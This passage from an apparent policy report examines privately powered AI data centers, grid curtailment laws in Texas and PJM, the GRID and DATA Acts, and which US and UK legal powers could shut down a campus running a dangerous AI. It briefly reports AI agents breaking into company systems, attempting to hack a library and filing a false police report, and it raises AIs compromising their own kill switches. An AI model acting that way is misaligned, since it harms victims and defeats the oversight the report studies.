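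The manufacturer may be able to intervene faster through the inverters, which run on software and often connect to the internet. In November 2024, during a dispute over sales rights, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message that they were not authorized for use there. The affected units were small and mostly in homes. The owner of an AI campus could guard against a remote shutdown by keeping the inverters off the internet, but would then have to install and check every software update on-site.

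## Texas, PJM and the GRID Act

Most large data centers still have a grid connection, and since 2025 officials have argued over when grid operators may cut them off. Texas passed a law that makes disconnecting them easier, and PJM proposed a similar rule that federal regulators mostly rejected. A US Senate bill, the GRID Act, would push large private data centers off the grid. All three aim to protect other customers from blackouts or higher bills, and none addresses what the chips compute.

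### Who gets cut first in Texas

Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. During the February 2021 freeze, millions of Texas households had lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. Travis Kavulla, a vice president at the power company NRG, told Utility Dive that the law should keep large customers from "drinking the milkshake of all other Texas power customers."

The law's connection standards apply to customers who want a new or larger grid connection and would use more than 75 MW at one site. The state's Public Utility Commission can lower that threshold. The standards don't cover a campus that operates off the grid, because it isn't asking for a connection. They would apply to Amazon's GW Ranch only when it moved to grid service.

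According to a Texas House committee's *Bill Analysis* of a late draft of the bill, the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), can direct local utilities in an emergency to make data centers and other large customers start their backup generators or reduce demand. ERCOT must first use nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market. It must also give "reasonable notice" that such an order may come, but the draft set no minimum number of hours. To help ERCOT plan, owners must disclose backup generators that can supply at least half their site's demand.

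If the shortage continues, ERCOT orders utilities to shed load (cut customers off), as it did in February 2021. Before a new large customer connects, Senate Bill 6 requires equipment that lets the utility curtail that customer during load shedding. The utility should coordinate the cut with the customer as far as it can.

Accounts differ on which sites this covers. Utility Dive gives a threshold of 75 MW, but law firm Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* says it applies to every noncritical customer that takes power at transmission voltage and connects after December 31, 2025. The broader reading is probably right, because Butler Snow cites the relevant section of the enacted law and the House analysis describes the same scope.

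Texas also offers a voluntary program that pays customers of at least 75 MW to cut demand when ERCOT expects an emergency. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* notes that participants get at least 24 hours' notice and must stay curtailed until the emergency ends. Customers who already cut back when electricity prices rise can't join, since Texas would be paying them for something they do anyway.

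The rules for co-location apply when a new large customer wants to take power directly from an existing plant that has been selling to the grid. The commission can approve the arrangement, refuse it or attach conditions, but if it misses its deadline, the arrangement goes ahead. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions can require the data center to cut demand when the grid is under stress and the plant to make its capacity available to the grid. The Freestone County approval includes both kinds of conditions.

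The legislature left many details to the commission, which opened its rulemaking on June 30, 2025, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. It then split the work into separate rules for grid connections, demand forecasts, co-location and the paid program. Regulators were deciding co-location cases by May 2026, when they approved Freestone. The House draft gave the commission until the end of 2026 to revise how it charges customers for transmission.

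A data center with backup generators can keep some or all of its chips running when ERCOT orders it off the grid. For example, a 500 MW campus with 300 MW of generators would need to switch off only 200 MW of load. With 500 MW of generators, it could keep all its chips running until the fuel ran out.

Air permits may limit how long a data center can run its diesel generators, because Senate Bill 6 doesn't exempt a site from its emissions limits. A data center that had used up its generators' permitted hours would have to cut demand instead.

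### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

PJM is planning for a worse shortage. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports that PJM expects peak demand to grow by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for roughly 30 GW of it. PJM's summer 2026 auction to line up enough power plants for the year starting in June 2028 came up 6.8 GW short.

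On August 13, PJM asked FERC to approve its Interim Resource Adequacy Service. The plan would cover new customers of at least 50 MW that connect after June 1, 2027, without bringing enough new generating capacity to match their demand. In a shortage, PJM would tell utilities to reduce those customers' demand before it called on existing customers who are paid to cut back. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) notes that data centers with backup generators could switch to them.

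A 500 MW data center that brought 300 MW of new capacity would have had 200 MW exposed to these cuts. The new capacity generally counted only if it was offered in PJM's auctions for ten years in a row. A private plant isolated from the grid couldn't do that, so the plan rewarded developers for adding power plants to the grid. PJM also offered to pay data centers for cutting demand, at up to half the rate it charges power plants that fail to deliver in an emergency.

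FERC rejected the plan on October 9, partly because it seemed to intrude on states' authority over retail sales, including a utility's sales to a data center (SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026)). FERC also found that PJM hadn't shown that the rest of the plan was fair, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*.

PJM had anticipated part of this. When it announced the plan in July, its board chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that "state action will be essential" because PJM can't assign retail costs to individual data centers (Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*).

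FERC did accept one part of the plan, a registry of customers with a peak demand of 50 MW or more. It will record each customer's location, power use and backup generation. State regulators and FERC will be able to see the entries, subject to confidentiality rules, while the public will see only totals. The registry should make data centers on PJM's grid much easier to track. But PJM relies mainly on utilities for the information, and an off-grid campus may have no utility to report it.

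In March, FERC had also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, which had asked it to confirm that PJM could refuse large customers it couldn't reliably supply. FERC found that the monitor hadn't shown that PJM needed this authority (RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026)). PJM can still order utilities to shed load in an emergency, but it has no rule that new data centers must be cut off first.

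PJM has a separate last-resort procedure for moving data centers onto their own generators. It requires an emergency order from the US Department of Energy under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. PJM obtained one during cold weather in January 2026. In May, PJM (2026) asked for another because of a heat wave in Maryland and Virginia. It expected 40.4 GW of generation to be out of service on May 18, much of it for maintenance, and hoped that running data centers on backup power would prevent household blackouts.

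PJM then added the procedure to its emergency manual in a revision due to take effect on July 23. Under the draft (PJM, 2026), PJM alerts the companies that own the transmission lines, which pass the instruction to local utilities, and the utilities contact the data centers. The data centers must be running on their own generators within 15 minutes. Versions of the draft also discussed what to do if a utility had to disconnect a site itself, either remotely or by sending workers to open the equipment by hand.

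| Measure | Sites covered | What the site must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas emergency order | New or expanded connections above 75 MW | Start backup generators or cut demand | Law since 2025 |
| Texas load shedding | New noncritical customers at transmission voltage | Have equipment that lets the utility curtail them | Law since 2025 |
| PJM interim service | New customers of 50 MW or more without matching capacity | Cut demand or switch to backup generators | Rejected by FERC |
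| PJM backup procedure | Data centers with backup generators | Run on them within 15 minutes | In PJM's manual; needs a federal order |

A data center that runs on its own generators relieves the grid as much as one that shuts down, because either way the electricity is available to someone else. Most of these measures would therefore not stop the computing at a site with enough generators. They may also encourage owners to install more generators, since McGuireWoods advises that large customers will have to consider the risk of curtailment when they design their backup power.

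### The GRID Act

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the GRID Act (S. 3852) in February 2026 with the stated aim of keeping data centers from raising household electricity bills. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026), Hawley argued that families "should not have to shoulder the burden" of those costs.

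The GRID Act (*Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act*), a U.S. Senate bill, covers private data centers with a demand of 20 MW or more. Starting 180 days after the bill became law, new data centers of this size would have to get all their energy, including backup, from sources separate from the grid. A campus couldn't keep even a small grid connection for emergencies. A front-of-the-meter contract like Microsoft's for the Crane reactor wouldn't qualify.

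Data centers already in operation could stay on the grid for up to ten years. For each one, the energy secretary would have to certify each year that it wasn't raising other customers' rates. An owner whose data center did raise rates could still qualify by paying to offset the increase. Data centers that federal agencies own or run, directly or through contractors, would be exempt.

The minimum penalty is $1 million a day. By Thomas's estimate of AI income, a data center of roughly 30 to 37 MW earns that much in daily revenue, so the penalty would be ruinous for the smallest sites the bill covers. A 1 GW campus would earn $27–33 million a day, and the minimum penalty would take about 3 or 4 percent of that. The bill doesn't authorize the energy secretary to disconnect a site that breaks the rule.

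Owners would also have to publish each data center's actual and expected use of electricity, gas and water, along with land purchases and utility contracts. Private power plants would have to follow environmental law according to their "actual use and emissions," which would make it harder for a company to argue, as xAI did in Southaven, that a turbine running for months on a trailer doesn't need a permit.

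The bill's most obvious practical problem is its 180-day deadline. A developer with a half-built campus and a promised grid connection would have to find another source of power in that time, which is far shorter than the wait for a large gas turbine. A national mandate would lengthen the wait for smaller generators too.

The GRID Act might not lower household electricity bills. Utilities argue that a large customer that pays its full share helps cover the fixed cost of the grid, which leaves less for everyone else to pay. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where electricity use grew fastest had generally seen smaller price increases over the previous five years. That period mostly predates the rush of AI data centers, and PJM's auctions have since shown how quickly demand can exceed supply. But off-grid plants could still raise household costs,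 because most of them would burn gas. If their demand pushed up the price of gas, households would pay more for heating and for electricity from gas plants.

An islanded plant also can't help the grid in an emergency. ERCOT can call on the plant at Freestone, but under the GRID Act a new campus's generators would supply only the campus, even if its neighbors lost power.

Unless Congress passes the bill in the next few weeks, it will expire in early January 2027 and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, which should help Blumenthal get a hearing. Both parties also worry about household electricity costs, and Hawley's announcement quotes President Trump as opposing higher electricity bills caused by data centers. But the bill would normally need 60 Senate votes and Trump's signature, and his administration has favored a voluntary pledge by technology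 companies to cover the cost of their power. Congress seems more likely to adopt the bill's reporting requirements, or rules on who pays for the grid, than to require every new data center to stay off it.

### Making private power easier

The DATA Act, introduced in January 2026 by Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would encourage off-grid power without requiring it. The bill would create a category of supplier, the "consumer-regulated electric utility," that is exempt from federal regulation under the Federal Power Act. To qualify, a supplier must have no physical connection to the public grid and serve new customers. FERC already has little authority over such plants, so developers would mainly gain certainty that they are exempt.

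State law is often the bigger obstacle. In much of the country, a company that sells electricity becomes a public utility, and the local utility may have the exclusive right to serve the area. A developer can avoid these rules by owning its power plant, but it can't always hire a specialist like VoltaGrid to own the plant and sell it the electricity.

Several states changed these rules in 2025. New Hampshire exempted off-grid electricity suppliers from most utility regulation. Utah let new customers of 100 MW or more buy from suppliers other than the local utility, including through private systems with no grid connection. West Virginia allowed private microgrids for data centers and barred local governments from using zoning or noise rules to block them. Ohio created its 45-day approval track for behind-the-meter plants.

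FERC has left much of the question of curtailment to state regulators, and these laws shrink those regulators' role. A state can require a data center to accept curtailment as a condition of grid service, but that condition has less force if the developer can easily choose private power instead.

### What a grid operator would lose

A disconnection order already has limited value for stopping AI, since grid operators can use it only to protect the grid and backup generators can keep a campus running without grid power. It still has some value at a campus like Stargate Abilene, whose turbines can't carry the full load. If lawmakers ever authorized disconnection for other reasons, the utility's equipment for cutting off a campus would already be in place.

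The GRID Act would remove that equipment from every new private AI campus and, within ten years, from existing ones. It would also take these campuses out of the systems regulators are building to track data centers. In October 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, asked FERC to let it register the owners and operators of "computational loads" (Troutman Energy Report). A campus with no grid connection would probably not have to register. The GRID Act's public reports would replace some of the lost information, but the DATA Act has no comparable requirement.

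Congress could protect household bills without giving up this control. For example, it could require off-grid campuses to install shutoff equipment of the kind Texas requires for new large customers on its grid, and name an agency that could use it, but neither bill does this.

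## Who can order a privately powered data center to shut down

Suppose the US government decides that the AI running at a Texas data center is dangerous and must be stopped the same day. The data center gets 500 MW from its own gas turbines and has no grid connection or large fuel store. The owner refuses, so officials need a law that lets them turn off the generators or the computers, or cut off the gas supply.

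*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considered a similar emergency at data centers that use the grid. It found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that courts were the realistic route if companies wouldn't act voluntarily. Both findings mostly hold for the Texas campus, but several emergency laws would let officials issue some kind of order within hours, though a court might later overturn it.

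Most of these laws deal with other dangers, such as blackouts or polluted air, and their fines are small compared with AI revenue. Thomas estimates that a 500 MW campus earns about $14–16 million a day.

### Emergency orders to power plants

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue orders without notice or a hearing during wartime or when electricity, generating equipment or fuel runs short. As the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824a* puts it, the secretary can require "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as will best meet the emergency. That wording covers an order to run a plant but doesn't mention an order to stop one.

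In 2026 the Department of Energy used Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to get data centers' own generators running. The department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c): ERCOT 202-26-01* (2026) records a January 24 order for Texas. Two days later, the department announced similar orders for PJM and Duke Energy in *Secretary Wright issues two emergency orders to stabilize the grid* (2026). *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that these orders could force data centers to run on diesel, though Utility Dive found that PJM was looking for volunteers.

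PJM requested a more detailed order in May, when it expected less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak on May 18. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) let PJM direct backup generators at data centers to run through May 20, whether or not they were synchronized with the grid, but it did not require any data center to stop computing. It exempted generators that serve critical sites such as hospitals and gas pipelines, and it required PJM to give the department a list of any generators it used.

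The secretary could try ordering the Texas campus to send its electricity to the public grid. That might work at a co-located plant, which is already connected to the grid, but someone would have to build a connection to the Texas campus first. The owner could also argue that the Federal Power Act generally does not cover generators and private lines that serve only their owner. The act's general civil penalty is about $1.5 million a day, or roughly a tenth of the campus's daily revenue.

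Section 202(c) could help keep a campus open. A company that obeys an order isn't liable for environmental violations the order made necessary, and citizens can't sue over them. If the secretary ordered xAI's turbines in Southaven to run during a power shortage, the NAACP could not sue over emissions that the order required. Orders that conflict with environmental law expire after 90 days, but the secretary can renew them.

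### Dangerous exhaust and dangerous pipes

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act lets the government stop a generator if its pollution presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health, welfare or the environment (U.S. Code, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 7603*). The EPA normally asks a federal court to halt the pollution. If a lawsuit would be too slow, the agency can issue the order itself, after consulting state and local authorities and trying to confirm its facts.

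The order takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days, or longer if the EPA sues within that time. Congress has widened this power since 1970. The original law, quoted in George Washington University's *Legislative History and a Recounting of § 303 Uses*, also required the EPA to have evidence that state and local authorities had failed to act.

The EPA's emergency power under section 303 of the Clean Air Act works quickly when the pollution is obvious. In November 1971, the agency went to court during a smog emergency in Birmingham, Alabama, and a judge ordered 23 companies to cut their emissions. In May 2021, the EPA itself ordered a refinery in the US Virgin Islands to stop operating after it had showered nearby homes with oil. Cases take much longer when the harm is disputed. The government sued a Louisiana chemical plant in 2023 and dropped the case two years later without a final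 ruling.

At the Texas campus, the EPA would need evidence that the exhaust was dangerous and couldn't rely on dangers from the AI. If officials exaggerated the pollution to stop the computing, a judge could reject the order as a pretext. The Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census for that reason in 2019. Defying an order can bring penalties of more than $120,000 a day, which is under 1 percent of the campus's revenue, but a knowing violation can also lead to prison.

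Stopping the gas would shut down the campus within about an hour, as at Project Jupiter. The federal pipeline safety agency can order a pipeline restricted or closed without first holding a hearing if the pipeline's condition creates an imminent hazard. The order must go no further than the hazard requires, and the pipeline company can ask for a prompt review. The Texas Railroad Commission does most of the enforcement for pipelines that lie entirely within the state.

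The pipeline company faces a penalty of roughly $270,000 a day, up to about $2.7 million for a related series of violations. It doesn't earn AI revenue and has little reason to defy its regulator. But the order has to address a hazard in the pipeline itself, and a court would probably overturn one that closed a sound pipeline because of what the customer's computers were doing.

The president's power to ration gas under the Natural Gas Policy Act has the same weakness, because the president must first declare that a severe shortage endangers supplies to homes and other high-priority users. There would be no grounds for that declaration in mild weather with plenty of gas. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and fines for disobeying an allocation order can exceed $1 million.

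### Defense production and foreign threats

The Defense Production Act comes closer to covering the computers themselves. It lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. Under Commerce Department rules, an allocation order can require a company to stop making a product, stop using a facility or divert it to another purpose. Read literally, the rules allow an order to shut off a hall of AI chips.

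The Defense Production Act is meant to secure scarce supplies, however. Under its rules, officials can issue an allocation order only when simpler tools, such as putting defense contracts first, won't provide enough. In 2020 the government used this power to keep medical masks in the country. In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms, which would have expanded the supply of AI rather than restricted it.

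A court might therefore rule that the act doesn't allow a ban. The government could have a stronger case if it took over the chips for defense work, which would leave the owner with no chips to run its model on. The maximum penalty for disobeying is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The campus earns $10,000 in about a minute, so only the prison term would deter its managers.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president, after declaring a national emergency, block the use of property in which a foreign country or citizen has any interest. Many AI developers have foreign investors, so this power could cover their chips. An order can take effect the same day, and a willful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

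But the threat must come largely from abroad. An AI system built in Texas by an American company doesn't qualify unless, for example, foreign hackers have taken control of it. In 2020 two judges blocked restrictions on TikTok because the act protects the exchange of "informational materials," and a chatbot company could make the same argument. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act doesn't authorize tariffs.

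An export control order has already led a company to shut off frontier models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026). Export law can treat giving a foreign national access to technology as an export, even inside the United States. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had responded by disabling both models for every customer. The ban lasted weeks, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (ABC News, 2026).

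This shows that Washington can get a model withdrawn almost overnight, whatever powers the data center. It is a less useful precedent for the Texas campus, because the order limited only who could use two models, Anthropic could still run others on its chips, and Anthropic complied. Shivaram (2026), in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*, reported confusion over whether the government had the authority to suspend AI at all. This may not have helped Anthropic much, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual court review of agency decisions.

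### Cutting the communication lines

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities. The president can close radio stations, which would include a satellite link, after proclaiming a national emergency. Closing wires and cables requires a proclamation that there is a war or threat of war involving the United States. Almost all of a large campus's data travels over fiber, so the stricter condition for wires and cables would apply.

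Without a network connection, the AI couldn't serve customers or attack other computers, but a training run could continue because its chips are all on the campus. Colgan and colleagues also warn that officials would have to block every network path, which means reaching many private companies. The maximum fine for a corporation is normally $5,000.

A judge who agreed that there was an emergency would still have to decide whether a data center is a communications facility. A definition broad enough to include data centers would also let a president silence websites. Wheeler worried about this kind of abuse in *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, where he asked whether a president could shut down the internet.

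### Governors and fire officials

State emergency laws are often broader than federal ones. The Texas definition of a disaster includes a "cybersecurity event," so it could cover an AI system breaking into other computers. After declaring a disaster, the governor can take over private property if necessary to respond to the disaster, and the state must compensate the owner. An order to take over a data center could cover the whole campus and take effect within hours. The maximum penalty for disobeying is a $1,000 fine or 180 days in jail, but the governor could also send state police to the site.

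Governors used similar laws to close thousands of businesses in March 2020, and courts let most of those closures stand at first. That October, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the state's governor had lacked authority for her emergency orders since the end of April. A ruling that takes months may come too late to matter if an official only needs to shut down a data center for a few weeks. But a company with billions of dollars at stake would sue the same day, and a judge could quickly suspend the order. In Texas, persuading the governor to act may be a larger obstacle than a lawsuit.

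Under the model fire code that many states and cities adopt, a fire official can physically shut down a site by having its utilities disconnected to remove an immediate hazard. This can happen within minutes during a battery fire or a gas leak. The official can't lawfully do this because of a software risk, and a judge would recognize a sudden inspection as a pretext. Some Texas campuses might have no local fire code, since a county there can adopt one only if it has more than 250,000 residents or borders a county that does.

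### Going to a judge

A court order can apply to the computers directly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the owner if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once. Anyone who disobeys can go to jail for contempt, and US marshals can enter the site and stop the turbines.

The government would still need to show that the owner was probably violating some law. That would be easiest if the AI were already committing crimes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. If the AI on the Texas campus did the same, prosecutors could also ask for a warrant to seize the servers as tools of a crime.

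Courts have stopped harmful software before. In April 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut let the government take control of Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. The FBI then sent commands that stopped the malicious program on those machines.

The government's case is much harder to make if the AI has done nothing illegal but has failed an alarming safety test. The government could argue that the campus is a public nuisance. In 1895 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a rail strike even though no statute specifically authorized it, but that strike was already blocking trains and mail. A judge asked to stop a training run because of a prediction would have to weigh uncertain evidence against a guaranteed loss of millions of dollars a day, and would probably want to hear from both sides first.

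### Laws aimed at AI itself

No US federal law in force in late 2026 lets an agency halt an AI model or a data center because the AI is dangerous. The closest proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leading companies would have to build the kill switch.

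A switch of this kind would work the same way on or off the grid. It would also depend on the company's own systems, which the AI might have compromised. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI system and paying too little attention to how anyone would do it. Klaassen and Frazier, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), think even the decision to stop a system is still dangerously unclear, including what evidence would justify it.

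*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarizes another bill, which proposes a moratorium on AI data centers. The moratorium targets new construction, so it would have little effect on a campus that is already running.

State AI laws now in force mostly require disclosure. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million. It gives no official the power to stop a model. New York's similar law starts in January 2027. The Texas attorney general can ask a court to block AI systems built for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves, but this power wouldn't cover a system that became dangerous by accident.

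California may go further. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's office released recommendations for mandatory safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the state and federal proposals published around then would allow emergency shutdowns, but none had become law.

Among laws already in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the authority to order a shutdown. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This authority covers what companies offer in Europe, so a developer could withdraw its model there and keep running it in Texas.

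Any new US authority to order a shutdown would face lawsuits. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Shutting down one data center would also leave copies of such a model running elsewhere.

### The San Francisco suit

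On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). No agency can order this. Former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin filed the suit for the nonprofits.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts block unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

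Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, then lists later incidents, including an attempt to hack a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Much of the argument relies on the companies' own statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

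An injunction would bind the companies wherever their chips were and however they got their power. To win one, the plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, since a fear of future harm isn't enough. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by ruling that an organization can count as a loss what it spends to counter a threat to its mission. The plaintiffs must also show why frontier development is unlawful or unfair, although no statute forbids it. A state judge may well decide that a national freeze on AI is a question for legislators.

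By November 13, no court had ruled and no company had responded. A freeze seems unlikely, but if the case survives the first motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, which might reveal how each company would stop a model in an emergency.

### How Britain compares

Britain, where developers plan several large AI campuses, has emergency laws better suited to shutting down a privately powered data center. The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers regulate or prohibit the *use* of gas and electricity during an energy emergency, while section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act has no equivalent wording. Ministers can use the British power only if energy supplies are threatened.

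Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make temporary regulations that confiscate property or prohibit specified activities if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The threat could come from an AI system, and the regulations could cover a data center's generators as well as its computers. Ministers must show that existing laws are inadequate and that the measures are proportionate. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless the government makes new ones. Ministers have been reluctant to use the act, and chose new legislation instead during the COVID-19 pandemic.

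In September, Antipov (2026) reported in *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр* that Britain was seeking a "red button" for AI that could switch off an entire data center as a last resort.

### The powers ranked

The table ranks the US powers by how useful each would be against the Texas campus, based on both speed and fit. The speeds are estimates of how soon a first order could take effect.

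| Rank | Power | Speed | What it reaches | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restraining order or seizure warrant | Hours to days | The owner and everything on the site | Good if the AI is breaking the law; uncertain if it only might |
| 2 | Governor's disaster powers | Hours | Everything on the site | Fair; broad wording, but the governor must be willing |
| 3 | Export controls | About a day | Who may use a model | Fair; the chips can do other work |
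| 4 | Defense Production Act | Days | Computers, generators or fuel | Fair; meant for securing supplies |
| 5 | Emergency economic powers | Hours | Property with a foreign interest | Fair for a foreign threat, otherwise poor |
| 6 | Fire and building codes | Minutes to hours | Buildings, generators and gas | Poor without a physical hazard |
| 7 | Clean Air Act section 303 | Days | Generators | Poor unless the exhaust is dangerous |
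| 8 | Pipeline safety order | Hours to days | Fuel | Poor unless the pipe is dangerous |
| 9 | Communications Act section 706 | Hours | Network links | Poor; fiber requires war or a threat of war |
| 10 | Gas emergency allocation | Days | Fuel | Poor without a gas shortage |
| 11 | San Francisco suit | Months to years | The companies it names | Aimed directly at AI, but untested |
| 12 | Federal Power Act section 202(c) | Hours | Generators | None; it orders plants to run |

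## How much frontier AI compute could run without the public grid

Cutting a campus off the public grid stops only the computing that needs the grid, so the value of being able to do this depends on how much AI computing could continue without it. No tracker publishes this share. A rough estimate from public data is that, in late 2026, private power plants could run about 11 percent of the capacity at the world's large AI data centers for as long as they kept receiving gas. The true figure is probably between 6 and 19 percent. xAI's turbines in Southaven account for about half of the 11 percent.

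### How much private generation is running

In mid-2026 Thomas counted 1,990 MW of private generation operating at US data centers: 1,498 MW at xAI's two Memphis sites, 360 MW at Stargate Abilene and 132 MW at the Vantage site in Virginia. Bloomberg Law reported that BloombergNEF had found about the same amount worldwide in March. In October Thomas wrote that the US total had nearly doubled, which implies just under 4 GW. A month later, according to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* cited Cleanview figures of 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction.

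Thomas had expected only 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of the year. Developers may have built faster than he thought, but Cleanview also rebuilt its tracker during those months and may have found plants it had missed.

The tracker's breakdown by manufacturer supports a lower number. Cleanview lists the five makers with the most equipment running or being installed, and their operating units add up to 2.7 GW. Smaller suppliers could account for the other 2.2 GW. The gap is much wider for plants under construction, where the top five makers have 4.3 GW and the total is 15.8 GW. The fifth maker, Siemens Energy, has 732 MW in all, so it would take at least 16 smaller suppliers to fill that 11.5 GW gap. The larger total more likely includes plants whose equipment hasn't arrived or whose maker Cleanview doesn't know.

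These totals leave out the emergency diesel generators at ordinary data centers, which could keep far more computing running for a short time. In July 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data center load in PJM switched to the data centers' own generators in a few moments, more than all the private gas plants could reliably carry. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar transfer of about 1.5 GW in northern Virginia two years earlier. But some of the largest AI campuses have little backup of this kind. According to Holbrook and colleagues, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has no on-site generation or backup batteries for its AI chips because the local grid is reliable enough.

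### The largest sites

| Site | On-site gas capacity | Grid connection | Could it run alone? | Who computes there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,486 MW of temporary turbines at the end of August, on the state's schedule | None listed | Yes, this is how it normally runs | xAI; Google as a customer |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 360 MW | Yes, about 1.2 GW | At most 30 percent of the campus | OpenAI |
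| Meta New Albany, Ohio (south plant) | 286.5 MW, due in 2026 | None | Yes | Meta |
| Meta New Albany (north plant) | 278 MW, under construction | None | Designed to | Meta |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | About 247 MW permitted | Yes | In part; it began off-grid in 2024 | Anthropic, as xAI's customer |
| Novva West Jordan, Utah | Undisclosed; the campus is planned for 175 MW | Yes, for at least one building | Unclear | Unconfirmed |
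| Vantage Sterling, Virginia | 132 MW | None in use | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Stargate Frontier, Shackelford County, Texas | 2.58 GW planned; the amount running is unknown | None | Designed to | OpenAI |

The information about xAI's customers comes from Axios. Industrial Info Resources lists each of Meta's New Albany plants at 286.5 MW, while Cleanview lists the northern one at 278 MW. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September that the Shackelford County campus was about to start.

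Novva is the hardest case to classify because its gas plant could be a full substitute for the grid or a way to add buildings faster than the utility could serve them. Cleanview dates the campus's 120 MW first phase to 2023, well before the gas plant became publicly known, so the data center must have had another source of power. Baxtel's *Novva* names Rocky Mountain Power as the utility for the third building. The Enterprise describes the whole campus as a 175 MW installation.

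### From generators to chips

The best available denominator comes from Epoch AI, which estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits. In late November, its data covered 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of *IT power*, the electricity their chips and other computing hardware can draw. Cooling and other equipment raise the total to 20.4 GW. Dividing 4.9 GW by 20.4 GW gives 24 percent, which is too high for several reasons.

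A plant's firm output is lower than its nameplate capacity, so the estimate has to be scaled down. Nebius's fuel-cell contract covers 328 MW of installed capacity but guarantees only about 250 MW, or 76 percent. Meta's New Albany plants each have 286.5 MW of generators, but Thomas calls them 200 MW plants, which is 70 percent. Enverus's spare-capacity ratios imply 67 percent for large turbines and about 90 percent for engines and fuel cells. For a fleet that is still mostly turbines, 75 percent seems a fair central estimate.

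The 20.4 GW figure already includes cooling, so it needs no further correction for it. Comparing generators with IT power would require first dividing the plants' output by about 1.3. This step is easy to get wrong because announcements often give a campus's size without stating which measure they use.

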